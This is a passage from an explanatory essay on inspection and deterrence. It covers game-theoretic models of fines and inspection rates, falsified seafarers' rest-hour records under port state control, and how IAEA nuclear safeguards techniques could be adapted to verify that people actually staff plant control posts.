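If *F* is smaller than *b*, then *b*/(*b* + *F*) is more than one half. But when *d* is 0.5, *qd* can't exceed one half even if the inspector attends every shift, so no inspection rate will deter the company. The regulator then has to raise the fine or improve the check. If visits exposed only one empty post in ten, the fine would have to be at least $18,000 for any inspection rate to deter the company.

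The same condition covers a company that cheats on every shift until an inspector catches it. At the 2.8% rate, the company gets away with 70 shifts on average, saves $140,000 and then loses that amount to the fine. But this works only if the regulator fines the company each time inspectors catch it. If the regulator waited until the end of the year and imposed a single fine for everything it had found, a company that had left the post empty all year would have saved about $2.2 million and would lose $140,000 plus the wages for the 15 or so shifts that inspectors had caught.

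### Why heavier fines may not reduce violations

So far the inspection rate has been fixed, but inspectors also respond to incentives. Suppose each visit costs the agency $1,000, the agency values catching a violation at $20,000, and a visit has a 50% chance of exposing an empty post. A visit is then worth making only if the company leaves the post empty on more than 10% of shifts.

Neither side can then settle on a fixed plan. If the company always cheated, the inspector would always visit, so the company would fill the post. The inspector would then stop visiting, and the company would start cheating again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts at random with probabilities that give the other nothing to gain by changing. In this example, the company leaves the post empty on 10% of shifts, and the inspector visits on 2.8% of all shifts.

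If the fine doubles to $280,000, the inspector still breaks even when 10% of shifts are empty, because that rate depends only on the cost of a visit, its chance of success and the value of a catch. The company might comply more often at first, but the inspector would then catch too few violations to justify his visits, and he would cut them until cheating was profitable again. In the new equilibrium, he visits fewer shifts (1.4%), and the company still leaves 10% of all shifts empty.

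Tsebelis (1990) made this argument about criminals and the police, challenging the view that tougher sentences reduce crime. In this model, a regulator that wants fewer violations should make visits cheaper or more effective. If a visit cost $500 instead of $1,000, violations would fall to 5% of shifts.

People don't follow the theory closely. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 people played a version of the game for money at the University of Leipzig. Some players could steal from one another, and others could pay to inspect them. A theft brought the thief 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. The heavier penalty reduced both thefts and inspections, but inspections fell less than predicted. In theory, players should have stolen half of the time under either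 penalty, and inspections should have fallen from 83% to 20% under the heavier one. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) also found in an experiment that fines deterred violations.

These results give some reassurance that penalties work. However, the Leipzig players had only 15 rounds to adjust to each penalty, while a power company and its regulator may have decades to learn each other's habits.

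*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. Penalties usually eliminated crime when they were heavy or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, while moderate penalties worked worst. But when inspectors were very scarce, the size of the penalty stopped mattering. Crime that was rare at the start then took over completely, presumably because inspectors found nothing and gave up, leaving nobody to stop it spreading. The model is too abstract for a nuclear regulator to use in setting penalties, but its results are another reason to worry about inspectors who stop looking when they find nothing.

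### Announcing the rate in advance

An agency can escape the paradox by announcing an inspection rate and keeping to it whatever it finds. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and Michael Maschler analysed it in 1966. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that an inspector who commits to the random schedule he would have used anyway can secure compliance for as long as he has inspections left.

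In the example, the agency would announce the same 2.8% rate as before, and the company would go from leaving the post empty on 10% of shifts to always filling it. At exactly the break-even rate, the company does equally well whether or not it cheats, so the agency should go slightly above that rate by rounding up to 31 visits. Heavier fines also become useful again, because an agency that doubled the fine could halve its announced rate without encouraging violations.

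Such a promise is hard to keep because, once the company complies, every visit costs $1,000 and finds nothing, and whoever controls the budget will eventually ask why the visits continue. The NRC partly justified its 2026 cut by citing the plants' safety record, but a clean staffing record is a poor reason to inspect less if inspections are keeping it clean.

A legislature could help by requiring a minimum number of visits and protecting their funding. Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or similar device to decide whether to inspect, with a probability that others can verify. Or the agency could draw the year's inspection dates in January, publish a hash of the list, and release the list in December so that anyone could check whether it had dropped any dates.

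An agency's leaders may also be unable to tell whether their inspectors are keeping the promise. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that sees only how many offenders its inspectors catch. Suppose a plant has 1,000 shifts, and a visit to a shift with an empty post has a 50% chance of exposing it. Inspectors will catch about five violations whether they visit 50 shifts when a fifth of all shifts have empty posts or 500 shifts when only 2% do. The authority can't distinguish these cases by the number of catches, and most inspectors would prefer the lighter work. In the model, heavier punishment can then weaken deterrence, although inspectors who care strongly about preventing offences will choose the heavier work. An agency can avoid much of this problem by recording visits as well as violations.

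### Limited budgets and predictable visits

A company can count an inspector's visits. If it knows that he has used up his budget, it can cheat safely until the next budget period begins.

Suppose an agency can make only one visit in three nights, its inspector always detects an empty post, and the fine equals the saving from cheating. If the inspector comes on the first night, the company knows it can leave the post empty on the other two without being caught. In von Stengel's solution, the inspector should visit on the first night with a 25% chance, the second with 25% and the third with 50%. He will find no violation on the third night, because by then the company knows he is coming, but saving the visit until then leaves the company unsure on the first two nights whether he will come. If the inspector commits to this plan, the company keeps the post filled until the visit is over and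 then leaves it empty.

American nursing homes behave similarly. Government inspectors arrive unannounced about once a year, and roughly three-quarters of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) measured the homes' effort between visits using daily payroll records and care data. Effort stayed somewhat high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check on corrections. It then fell, and rose again as the next inspection approached. Patients' chances of survival followed the same pattern.

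Gandhi and his colleagues put these results into a model and estimated that the threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year. Making the timing unpredictable, with the same number of inspections, would save about 10% more lives, the same gain as from 10% more inspections on the present timetable. It would also leave some homes unvisited for longer, so the regulator would have 2.7% less information about quality in an average week. That loss seems small compared with the lives saved. The researchers found that inspections of mines, New York restaurants and drug factories were also partly predictable from the time since the last visit.

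Nursing homes also add staff while inspectors are in the building. Chen and Dillender (2025) found in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* that on the busiest day of an inspection, nurses at an average home work about ten more hours in total than usual, and nurse assistants work nearly seven more. Staffing returns to its usual level or slightly below the day after the inspectors leave. An inspector who counted only the staff he saw would therefore overestimate normal staffing, and would do better to check the payroll for the rest of the year.

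An agency can draw lots separately for every shift, so that a facility is as likely to be inspected right after a visit as at any other time. A 2.8% chance on each of a year's 1,095 shifts produces 31 visits on average, but the number could be as low as 20 in some years and as high as 42 in others, so the agency needs some inspectors in reserve.

A guard at the gate can give away even a randomly timed visit by phoning the control room. If this warning cut a visit's chance of exposing an empty post from 50% to 10%, the agency would need 155 visits a year instead of 31 to deter the same company. Letting inspectors walk straight in can therefore make deterrence much stronger without more visits.

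### How many records to check

Inspectors spend much of their time on records, and need to know how many to check. Suppose a log has *N* entries, *r* of them false, and the inspector picks *n* at random to compare with an independent record. Each false entry has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of his sample. The chance that all of them stay out is roughly this figure multiplied by itself *r* times, or (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*. If he is willing to accept a probability β of missing them all, he can set the two equal and solve for the sample size:

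*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*r*))

With 1,000 entries, ten of them false, and a 10% risk of missing them all, he has to check about 206. The number depends heavily on how much fraud he is looking for:

| False entries among 1,000 | Entries to check for a 90% chance of finding at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 900 |
| 5 | 369 |
| 10 | 206 |
| 50 | 45 |
| 100 | 23 |

The inspector doesn't know how many entries are false, so he has to decide how large a fraud he is prepared to miss, as international nuclear inspectors do for missing material. The size of the log matters much less if the share of false entries stays the same. He needs a sample of 228 for a log of 10,000 entries with 100 false, slightly more than for a log of 1,000 with 10 false.

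The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every false entry he checks. If he recognises only half of them, he has to double the sample to about 411. If only one entry is false, he would need to check 1,800 entries to have a 90% chance of finding it. There are only 1,000, so he needs a more reliable way to recognise false entries.

Deterring a fraud can take much less work than finding it. Suppose each of ten false entries hides an empty $2,000 shift, and a company that gets caught must repay the $20,000 and loses another $140,000. A 12.5% chance of detection is enough to make the fraud unprofitable, and an inspector can achieve that by checking 14 entries instead of 206, provided the company can't guess which 14.

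### False alarms

Inspectors also accuse honest companies by mistake. This is unfair, and weakens deterrence, because a company that may have to pay a fine anyway has less reason to comply. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, include this in the deterrence condition by comparing a violator's expected outcome with an honest party's, which includes losses from false alarms.

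In the running example, suppose a visit to a properly staffed post has a 2% chance of ending in a mistaken $140,000 fine. The inspector then needs 33 visits a year instead of 31. If the chance of a mistake were 25%, he would need 61. If he were as likely to fine a full post as an empty one, no number of visits would deter the company, since it would expect to pay the same in fines whether or not it obeyed the rule.

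The 2% error rate hardly affects deterrence, but with 33 visits a year, an honest plant would pay an average of $92,400 a year in mistaken fines. Raising the fine would make this worse unless the agency also made fewer visits. A heavier fine also gives the agency more reason to wait for a second, independent check before it punishes anyone.

Avenhaus and Okada also suggest judging a continuing inspection scheme by the average time it takes to raise an alarm, both when the inspected party complies and when it doesn't. With 33 visits a year, the inspector would take about three weeks to catch a plant that never filled the post, and would raise a false alarm at an honest plant about once every year and a half. Most regulators would probably find these times easier to discuss than probabilities.

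If it doesn't matter when the inspector discovers a violation, he can wait and judge all the evidence together, which should reduce mistakes. But an empty control room is dangerous for as long as it stays empty, so he can respond to a doubtful alarm by sending somebody to the plant immediately and decide later whether to impose a fine.

### How real companies and workers respond

The deterrence condition assumes that the inspected party knows the odds and weighs them calmly. To test this, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, worked with a tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Some firms received information about the chance of an audit and the size of the penalties. Mentioning audits made firms pay more tax, but they didn't respond to the information as the standard economic model predicts. The researchers think the letters frightened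 the firms, as a scarecrow frightens birds, and that the firms then gave little thought to the actual probability of an audit.

This suggests that announcing inspections may achieve more than the arithmetic implies, at least for a while, and that an agency can't rely on distinctions as fine as a 2.8% rate versus a 1.4% one. A nuclear plant that sees inspectors every week will probably judge the odds better than a small firm that has never been audited, so fear is likely to wear off sooner at the plant.

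Collusion is a bigger problem for heavy fines, because a company that faces a $140,000 fine would gain by paying an inspector any smaller sum to look away. In a model by Spengler (2012), a heavier penalty for the person who pays the bribe leads to fewer bribes, but bribed officials do what they were paid to do so much more often that corruption rises overall. A heavier penalty for the official reduces corruption. If that is right, a regulator should direct its toughest penalties at its own corrupt inspectors. It can also send inspectors in pairs chosen at random, so that the company has to bribe two people who may not trust each other.

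Many fines may be too small. Chen and Dillender studied 14 types of citation that nursing homes receive for poor care. Some led to lasting improvements, but those with lower fines and vaguer standards had little effect. Since the low fines and vague standards went together, the study can't separate their effects.

The NRC often imposes no fine. If a company that left a post empty had only a 21% chance of a $140,000 fine after being caught, in line with the NRC's more serious cases in 2025, the average fine would be $29,400, and inspectors would need about 140 visits a year instead of 31. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for deliberate fraud, which the NRC would punish more severely than an honest mistake that the company had reported itself. A notice may also hurt the company in other ways, for example by bringing extra inspections.

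The company's gain can also grow. If machines let it leave three posts empty at once, it saves $6,000 a shift, and the agency needs 90 visits a year to deter it with the same fine. A regulator that sets the fine as a multiple of the wages saved, instead of a fixed sum, doesn't have to revise it each time automation improves.

A large loss for a company can also fail to deter its operators. The long shutdown at Peach Bottom was very costly for the plant's owner, but the operators who fell asleep weren't trying to save the company money on wages, and they had little reason to expect a personal penalty. A heavy fine on the company can make its managers fill the posts and check on the crew, but it is much less likely to keep an exhausted operator awake at four in the morning. Shorter shifts may do more to keep operators awake.

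## Port inspections of foreign ships' crews and rest hours

Tired people are also a danger on ships, so international law limits how long crews may work. The officials who enforce the limits often work for a country other than the one that regulates the ship.

On October 29, 2026, Australian inspectors boarded the *Wooyang Venus*, a bulk carrier docked at Newcastle, New South Wales, after a complaint. The ship flew the Marshall Islands flag and a South Korean company managed it, so Australia had no say in the size of its crew. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) found that someone had falsified the crew's rest records to hide excessive working hours, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australia Bans Bulker After Finding Falsified Crew Work Records* (2026). It banned the ship from Australian ports for 90 days. False records had already contributed to the ship's detentions in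 December 2023 and August 2026.

A ship's flag state, the country that registers it, has the main duty to enforce the rules on board. Under port state control, any country whose port the ship visits (the port state) may also inspect it there, even if the flag state has not joined the convention the port state is enforcing. Inspectors work in their own country's ports, so no country has to let foreign inspectors into its territory.

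### The limits on crews and hours

The flag state issues each ship a safe-manning certificate, which lists the smallest crew, by rank, that it may sail with. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, publishes non-binding principles for setting this minimum.

Two conventions, one on seafarers' labour conditions and one on their training and watchkeeping, generally require at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 and 77 in any seven days. The crew may split the 10 hours into two periods, but one must last at least six hours. A seafarer can therefore lawfully work 91 hours a week, or up to 98 under exceptions in the training convention. Rest means time off duty, so it also has to cover meals, washing and calls home.

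Captains may suspend the rest-hour limits in an emergency. This is sensible, but it also gives them an explanation for some of the violations an inspector finds.

### Two or three hours on board

Port states can't inspect every ship, so they rank ships by risk. Most European countries coordinate their inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU), and many Asian and Pacific countries use the Tokyo MoU. Under both agreements, a ship's risk rating depends on its age and type, the records of its flag state and company, and the results of its earlier inspections. In the Paris region, a high-risk ship is normally due for inspection about every six months, and a low-risk ship only every two or three years.

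Inspectors start with the certificates, the watch schedule and the crew's daily rest records. Hours and manning are only two of the 16 items that SAFETY4SEA lists under the labour convention, and inspectors must also check the ship's equipment. *A Culture of Adjustment*, a World Maritime University study (Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues, 2020), quotes one inspector who said his list had about 98 points. Another described days when he had to inspect three ships, each taking two to three hours. An inspector who covers 98 points in two and a half hours has about 90 seconds for each.

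If the papers look right, the inspection normally ends there. To go further, the inspector needs "clear grounds", such as a missing or falsified record, evidence of excessive hours or a complaint. Many inspectors apply this rule to rest hours in an almost circular way, because they require evidence that a record is false before they make the comparison that would expose it.

An inspector who finds a violation can record it as a deficiency, order the ship to correct it before sailing, or detain the ship. In an earlier joint campaign on rest hours, inspectors could hold a ship until its crew had rested, according to Seatrade Maritime. But delays are expensive, and a port state may have to pay damages if it wrongly detains a ship. One inspector told Baumler and colleagues that in case of doubt, "you have to let it go".

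Inspectors rarely use these powers over rest hours. From 2018 to early August 2020, the US Coast Guard recorded 10,812 deficiencies on foreign ships. Only three concerned rest records or fitness for duty, compared with 381 for oil-pollution rules and another 77 for the oil record book, in which crews log how they handle oil.

### Comparing rest records with the ship's movements

Some jobs in port require particular crew members, so their rest records should show them working when those jobs were done. The checks below draw on advice that Baumler and colleagues prepared with inspectors from the International Transport Workers' Federation, a group of trade unions.

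| Event | Record of the time | Who should have been working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pilot guides the ship into port | Bell book, the crew's running notes of manoeuvres | Captain |
| The ship ties up or leaves | Bell book or port log | Captain, plus crew at the bow and stern |
| Loading starts or finishes | Cargo log | Chief officer |
| The ship takes on fuel | Fuelling record | Chief engineer |
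| An engine alarm sounds at night | Alarm recorder | Engineer on call |
| The galley serves breakfast | Meal timetable | Cook |

The crew keeps several of these records itself, so the inspector would do better to get the times from the pilot, the cargo terminal or the fuel supplier, whose copies the crew can't alter.

One ship in the study, DM, shows how well this comparison works and how badly an inspection can go wrong. In 2019 its officers honestly recorded that they had exceeded the limits. A port inspector read the records and issued a deficiency. The company blamed the crew's negligence and told them to discuss it at their next safety meeting. Four months later, the rest records showed no violations.

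A union inspector then compared the rest records with the bell book. The captain's record showed him resting until 8:00 a.m. on August 26, but a pilot had been guiding the ship to its berth from 3:54 to 7:00. The next afternoon, the ship finished handling cargo and moved to another berth while the captain and chief officer were both recorded as resting. The crew had apparently started falsifying their records because the port inspector had punished honest ones.

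Such comparisons won't reveal every lie. A mid-ocean repair may leave no trace outside the ship, and one chief officer said that records were much harder to falsify on short coastal voyages than on long passages. Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues (2026) interviewed 55 port inspectors for *Context matters* and found that inspectors seldom compared records and that seafarers were skilled at making them agree.

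Experience at sea may help inspectors detect violations. Of 11 port inspectors whom Baumler and colleagues surveyed, nine said violations were hard to detect. The two who disagreed had both been senior ship's officers.

### What crews admit

For the 2020 study, the researchers interviewed 81 people, including 20 seafarers and 21 port inspectors. A serving captain interviewed the seafarers and asked about "adjusting" records, because people might not admit to "forging" them. All 20 had adjusted records or seen others do it. Interviews with so few seafarers can show how crews falsify records, but not how common the practice is.

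*Quantifying an Inconvenient Truth* (Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) therefore used an anonymous online survey, which ran in six languages from June to December 2022. It analysed 6,304 valid responses, though not every respondent answered every question.

| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average working week | 74.9 hours |
| Usually rest less than 10 hours a day | 28.1% |
| Exceed the limits at least once a month | 88.3% |
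| Exceed them more than ten times a month | 16.5% |
| Sometimes adjust the record after exceeding the limits | 64.3% |
| Never adjust it | 31.6% |

Most of the remaining 4.1% said that somebody else, such as a superior, adjusted their records.

The sample was large but not random. Tired or angry seafarers may have been more likely to respond, and officers made up 76% of respondents although they are a minority of seafarers. Deck officers reported the most adjustment, so the survey probably overstates the share of all seafarers who do it. The 64.3% figure is a share of people, so it doesn't measure what share of the records is false.

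Still, other surveys found similar rates. In mid-2000s research by Cardiff University, only 37.3% of British seafarers said they never under-recorded their hours. In a 2016 survey of 340 junior deck officers from Latvia, the figure was 31%. A union-linked charity paid for both World Maritime University studies, but this can't explain why the earlier surveys agree with them.

### What inspectors find

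In *The Fatigue Blind Spot*, Hegamin-Younger (2026) examined more than 226,000 port inspections from 2021 to 2025 in the Paris, Tokyo and Caribbean regions. Inspectors cited the labour convention's rest rules 1,414 times and the training convention's fitness-for-duty rules 44 times, a combined rate of about six citations per 1,000 inspections.

She also writes that inspectors reported compliance above 90%, while seafarers "on those same vessels" put it at between 11.7% and 16.1%. The 11.7% figure matches the share of survey respondents who said they never exceeded the limits. However, the survey was anonymous, so probably no one could have matched its answers to particular ships. It is safer to compare what seafarers in general admit with what inspectors in general find.

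Rest records cover weeks, so short visits don't explain the gap. Seafarers in the survey exceeded the limits 7.1 times a month on average. At that rate, accurate records for a crew of 20 would show about 140 violations a month. Even at a tenth of that rate, they would show 14. Either crews are hiding most violations or inspectors are ignoring what they read, and the interviews suggest both happen.

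Inspectors sometimes run special campaigns, asking every ship the same extra questions for a few weeks or months, but these haven't closed the gap. AMSA's *Hours of Work and Rest* describes an Australian campaign in May and June 2022, for which the agency published the questions in advance. AMSA (2022) reported "general compliance", and most inspections found no deficiency in rest hours. Publishing the questions may have helped crews learn the rules, but it also gave them time to prepare their records.

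More recent joint campaigns have covered other subjects. From September to November 2024, the Paris and Tokyo countries checked wages and employment contracts in 8,134 inspections, according to Maritime NZ's *Port State Control inspection campaign promotes fair crew conditions at sea* (2025). The campaign that ended on November 30, 2026, was about securing cargo.

### Why crews falsify their hours

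In the 2024 survey, 80% of respondents agreed that crews adjusted records to avoid trouble at inspections, and 75% agreed that crews did so to avoid problems with the company. Only 31% mentioned financial gain. Some captains lose a bonus if their ships report violations, and some sailors accept illegal hours because they want the overtime pay.

Many seafarers work on short contracts and fear that they won't get another. In *Ship first*, Baumler, Bhatia and Kitada (2021) found that when a ship reported excessive hours, 67% of respondents said the company questioned how the officers were running the ship, and 49% said it told them to change the record. Only 22% said it sent more crew. They also drew on interviews with 20 seafarers and conclude that adjusting records seems a low-risk option. Seafarers risk their jobs by recording their hours truthfully, and false records will probably never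 be detected.

The software that seafarers use to record their hours makes it easier to falsify them. Three-quarters of the seafarers surveyed used dedicated software, which nearly always warned them when an entry broke the limits. They could then change the entry until the warning disappeared. If the software kept the original entry, as truck logs must, inspectors could at least see which hours somebody had changed.

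Shipping companies can also redistribute violations among officers before reporting them. One captain said that oil companies' inspectors, who check the tankers those companies hire, tolerated two violations per officer each month. If one officer had three and another had one, the shipping company told them to record two each. An inspector could look for this by checking whether many officers report a number of violations at or just below the limit.

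### When the permitted crew can't obey the rule

Baumler and colleagues argue that the root cause is flag states' approval of crews too small for the work. Arithmetic supports this for ships where two officers alternate six-hour bridge watches. Each officer stands watch for 84 hours a week, which leaves seven hours for mooring, cargo, drills and paperwork under the weekly limit of 91. If an officer finishes each watch ten minutes late, neither of his daily rest periods reaches six hours, though the rules require that one does. A French study submitted to the IMO in 2015 found that ships on this system couldn't provide the required six-hour rest.

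In 2004, British investigators similarly took the false records of one ship, the *Jackie Moon*, as a strong sign that it couldn't keep to its schedule legally, even though it carried the crew its certificate required. Nuclear workers likewise signed for rounds that didn't fit into their shifts.

Flag states compete for shipowners, who can register their ships elsewhere, so they have a reason to approve small crews. The certificate sets only a minimum, and the company is still legally required to provide enough people for the voyage. But an owner who adds two officers has to compete with one who sails with the minimum.

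Some shipowners' representatives told the researchers that the present limits were sufficient and that evidence of falsification was mostly anecdotal, though the 2024 survey makes that last claim hard to defend. They also blamed paperwork, inspections and seafarers who stay up watching videos. They have a point about inspections. One chief engineer said an inspector insisted on a drill just after the crew had finished an exhausting refuelling, because the inspector had six other ships to visit.

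Small crews probably explain much of the falsification, but not all of it. Three-quarters of respondents wanted more crew, about three extra people per ship on average. Ferries and cruise ships, which carry large crews, had the least adjustment of records, although they differ from cargo ships in many other ways. Even with enough crew, a captain might hide violations to protect his bonus.

Baumler and colleagues recommend treating the two-watch system itself as clear grounds for a detailed inspection. Inspectors would then be able to choose ships by their watch system, which is hard to hide, without first proving that a record is false. The change would also pressure owners to add a third officer.

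### What sharing inspection data achieves

Inspectors in one port can use shared data to see what colleagues found in another. The Paris MoU website, which carries *Paris and Tokyo MoUs launch 2026 Concentrated Inspection Campaign on Cargo Securing* (2026), also publishes ships' risk ratings, companies' performance, and current detentions and bans. Sharing saves work because each region needs to inspect a ship only once in a joint campaign. It also gives flag states and companies a reason to care about their records, since a poor record brings more inspections and may put off customers.

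Sharing inspection results between countries can't correct a false record that nobody detected. If an inspector accepts invented rest hours, the clean result lowers the ship's risk rating, and other countries may inspect it less often. A ship whose crew reports violations can end up with a higher risk rating than one whose crew hides them.

Coverage also varies by region. Hegamin-Younger found 6.1 fatigue-related deficiencies per 1,000 inspections in the Paris region and 7.1 in the Tokyo region, but only 2.8 in the Caribbean. She attributes the lower figure to limited resources, not better compliance. She also found that ships cited for a faulty bridge alarm had about a quarter of the usual odds of a watchkeeping accident over the next year, perhaps because the citation made their owners more careful. But no other fatigue-related deficiency had a significant effect, so this result may be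 due to chance.

A port state can also abuse its power to detain. The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships* reports that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission objected to China's inspections of Panama-registered ships. Outsiders can use published inspection data to help judge such a complaint, for example by checking whether one flag's ships suddenly face far more detentions than similar ships under other flags.

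A national ban applies only in the country's own ports and waters. The *Wooyang Venus* left Newcastle for Korea two days after the inspection, and Australia's ban did not stop it from trading elsewhere.

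## Nuclear safeguards as a model for verifying human work

A port state can inspect foreign ships that enter its ports, but foreign inspectors can see a power station's crew only if the host country lets them in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with inspections of this kind. It uses a system called safeguards to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

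### How the IAEA checks a declaration

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks the declaration in several ways that support one another. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary describes them.

The agency starts with the design of each plant. The state fills in a questionnaire about the layout, the equipment, and the form, quantity and flow of nuclear material. Inspectors visit the plant to check the answers. The state must update the questionnaire whenever it plans a modification that matters for safeguards.

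Inspectors also check the accounts. Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. Its books should show 520 kg. If a stocktake finds 517 kg, the other 3 kg is "material unaccounted for". It may be stuck in the pipes, somebody may have measured badly, or somebody may have taken it. Inspectors measure some of the material themselves, so they do not have to rely on the factory's scales.

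Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, they do not have to measure the contents again. They also wipe surfaces to collect particles of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal work that the state never declared. At some plants they make random inspections at short notice, so the operator has little time to hide evidence.

Until the early 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on the material that states declared. When some states were found to have undeclared material and sites, the agency started a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Finding undeclared sites takes different methods from checking declared ones.

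### How much and how soon

Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so the IAEA defines a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The agency also sets timeliness goals for how soon it should detect a diversion. The goals below come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, and the agency still applied the one-month goal to Iran in 2025.

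| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make metal weapon parts | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

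Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how thoroughly to check and the timeliness goal to decide how often. They have to detect a state taking 8 kg of plutonium, whether it does so in one night or at 22 grams a day for a year. The 2001 glossary gives two target probabilities for using the accounts to detect a loss, 90% and 20%, and usually limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

A staffing treaty would also need a significant quantity and a timeliness goal. The significant quantity might be the smallest number of empty posts that would let a plant run without human consent. The timeliness goal would depend on how long the state needed to replace the crew with automation. If it first had to fit motors to hand-turned valves, that might take months, and a few visits a year could be enough. But if the automation was already installed and the operators were redundant, the state could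 send them home the same day, and no schedule of visits would detect that in time.

### The same techniques applied to a crew

Most safeguards techniques have a rough equivalent in staffing, and so do the ways to cheat them.

| Technique | Staffing equivalent | How a state could cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design information | A list of posts and of the actions that need a person | Load different software after the visit |
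| Material accounts | Hours the posts require, compared with hours people worked | Invent workers |
| Seals | Seals on the cabinets that contain the controls | Add a second route to the equipment |
| Cameras | Pictures of each post | Put an unqualified person in the chair |
| Environmental samples | Traces of people, such as carbon dioxide in the control-room air | Let anybody sit in the room |
| Random visits at short notice | A surprise count of the crew | Bring in staff from another plant |

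A plant could hide a staffing shortage by borrowing workers from another site during an inspection. The IAEA's list of concealment methods for nuclear material includes the same tactic, along with replacing missing fuel with dummies. People are much easier to move between sites than fuel. Inspectors could respond by visiting several plants at the same hour and checking each worker's identity.

Of the nuclear safeguards measures, environmental sampling probably has the weakest equivalent for verifying human work. Uranium particles can stay on a wall for years, but the carbon dioxide people exhale clears from a ventilated room within hours. Inspectors also could not use it to tell an operator from a cleaner.

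### An illustrative labour account

The material account may be the most promising technique to copy. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a rule requires six posts to be filled around the clock all year. That takes 6 × 8,760 = 52,560 hours of work. If each person spends 1,800 hours a year at a post, after holidays, sickness and training, the plant needs 29.2 people, or 29 with a little overtime. Suppose the company then secretly automates two of the posts. The other four need only 35,040 hours, which is the work of 19 or 20 people, so the company has to account for 17,520 hours that nobody worked.

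| Record | Six posts filled | Four posts filled | What the company has to do to hide the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payroll | 29 people | 19 or 20 | Invent about ten workers or pay people to pretend |
| Licences | 29 in active use | 19 or 20 | Forge about ten licences or put the pretenders through the exams |
| Door records | 52,560 hours | 35,040 hours | Get somebody to carry about ten extra badges |
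| Radiation doses | Readings for 29 people | 19 or 20 | Produce believable readings for about ten more |

Dose records would help mainly with workers who walk through radiation areas. Control-room operators may receive so little radiation that their badges would show much the same reading as badges left in a drawer.

If the company doesn't invent workers, it has to claim that its remaining staff work very long hours. Twenty people would each need to work 2,628 hours a year, which is more than 50 hours a week with no holidays. An inspector would probably question that at a power station, but it might look normal on a ship, where crews often work longer weeks.

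If the company does invent workers, the inspector can choose names from the payroll and ask to meet those people. If ten of the 29 names are false, a random choice of five has a 90% chance of including at least one. The company could instead pay ten real people to say that they work there. But at the earlier example's $2,000 a shift, the two posts cost $4.38 million a year. Paying them full wages would use up the whole saving, and any of the ten could reveal the deception. A state that wanted automation for strategic reasons might accept the cost, so inspectors should also test some of the people they meet on a simulator.

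Smaller cuts are much harder to see. If the company empties the two posts only at night, it saves 5,840 hours a year, the work of about three people. The other 26 must then claim about 2,020 hours each, which could easily pass for ordinary overtime. One empty shift a week amounts to 416 hours a year, or 0.8% of the total, and would go unnoticed among sick days and swapped shifts. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when a state hides a theft within normal measurement error. A yearly account can expose a large, lasting cut in staff, but inspectors need surprise visits and cameras to find occasional empty posts.

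The four records also give a foreign inspector less independent evidence than they give a domestic inspector, because the inspected state controls the tax office and the licensing regulator. A foreign inspector therefore has to count people himself, as the IAEA makes its own measurements.

### Where the comparison fails

If 8 kg of plutonium leaves a store in March, an inspector can still measure the shortfall in December. An operator's absence one night in March leaves nothing to measure later, so the inspector has to observe the post at the time or rely on somebody else's record.

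The obvious response is to monitor the posts continuously with cameras. If one camera at each of the six posts took a picture every ten minutes, the inspectors would receive 315,360 pictures a year. A person could look through them in 88 hours at one second each, and software could do most of the sorting. Some states already let IAEA equipment send data to the agency remotely. The inspectors would have to own and seal the cameras, because otherwise a state could supply fake pictures. Workers would have reason to object to constant filming, as truck drivers do, and a state might not want foreigners constantly watching its control rooms.

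The pictures would show that someone was there, but not that he controlled anything. All 29 people in the labour account could be real, licensed and awake while the plant ran itself. This is a more basic difference between nuclear material and human work, because eight kilograms of plutonium are dangerous whatever anyone thinks, while an hour of work counts only if the plant would not have proceeded without the worker.

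Resident foreign inspectors could test whether people really control a plant better than cameras can. They could question operators without warning, or take away an operator's key and see whether the equipment still moved. Keeping one inspector at a plant around the clock would take about five people, or ten if they worked in pairs. That is affordable for a few dozen important plants, but not for every port and factory. Resident inspectors can also miss problems. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in the United States, they failed to discover that staff had been sleeping on duty for months, even though the inspectors worked for their own country's government. Foreign inspectors would probably get less help from the staff, and the host country might suspect them of spying.

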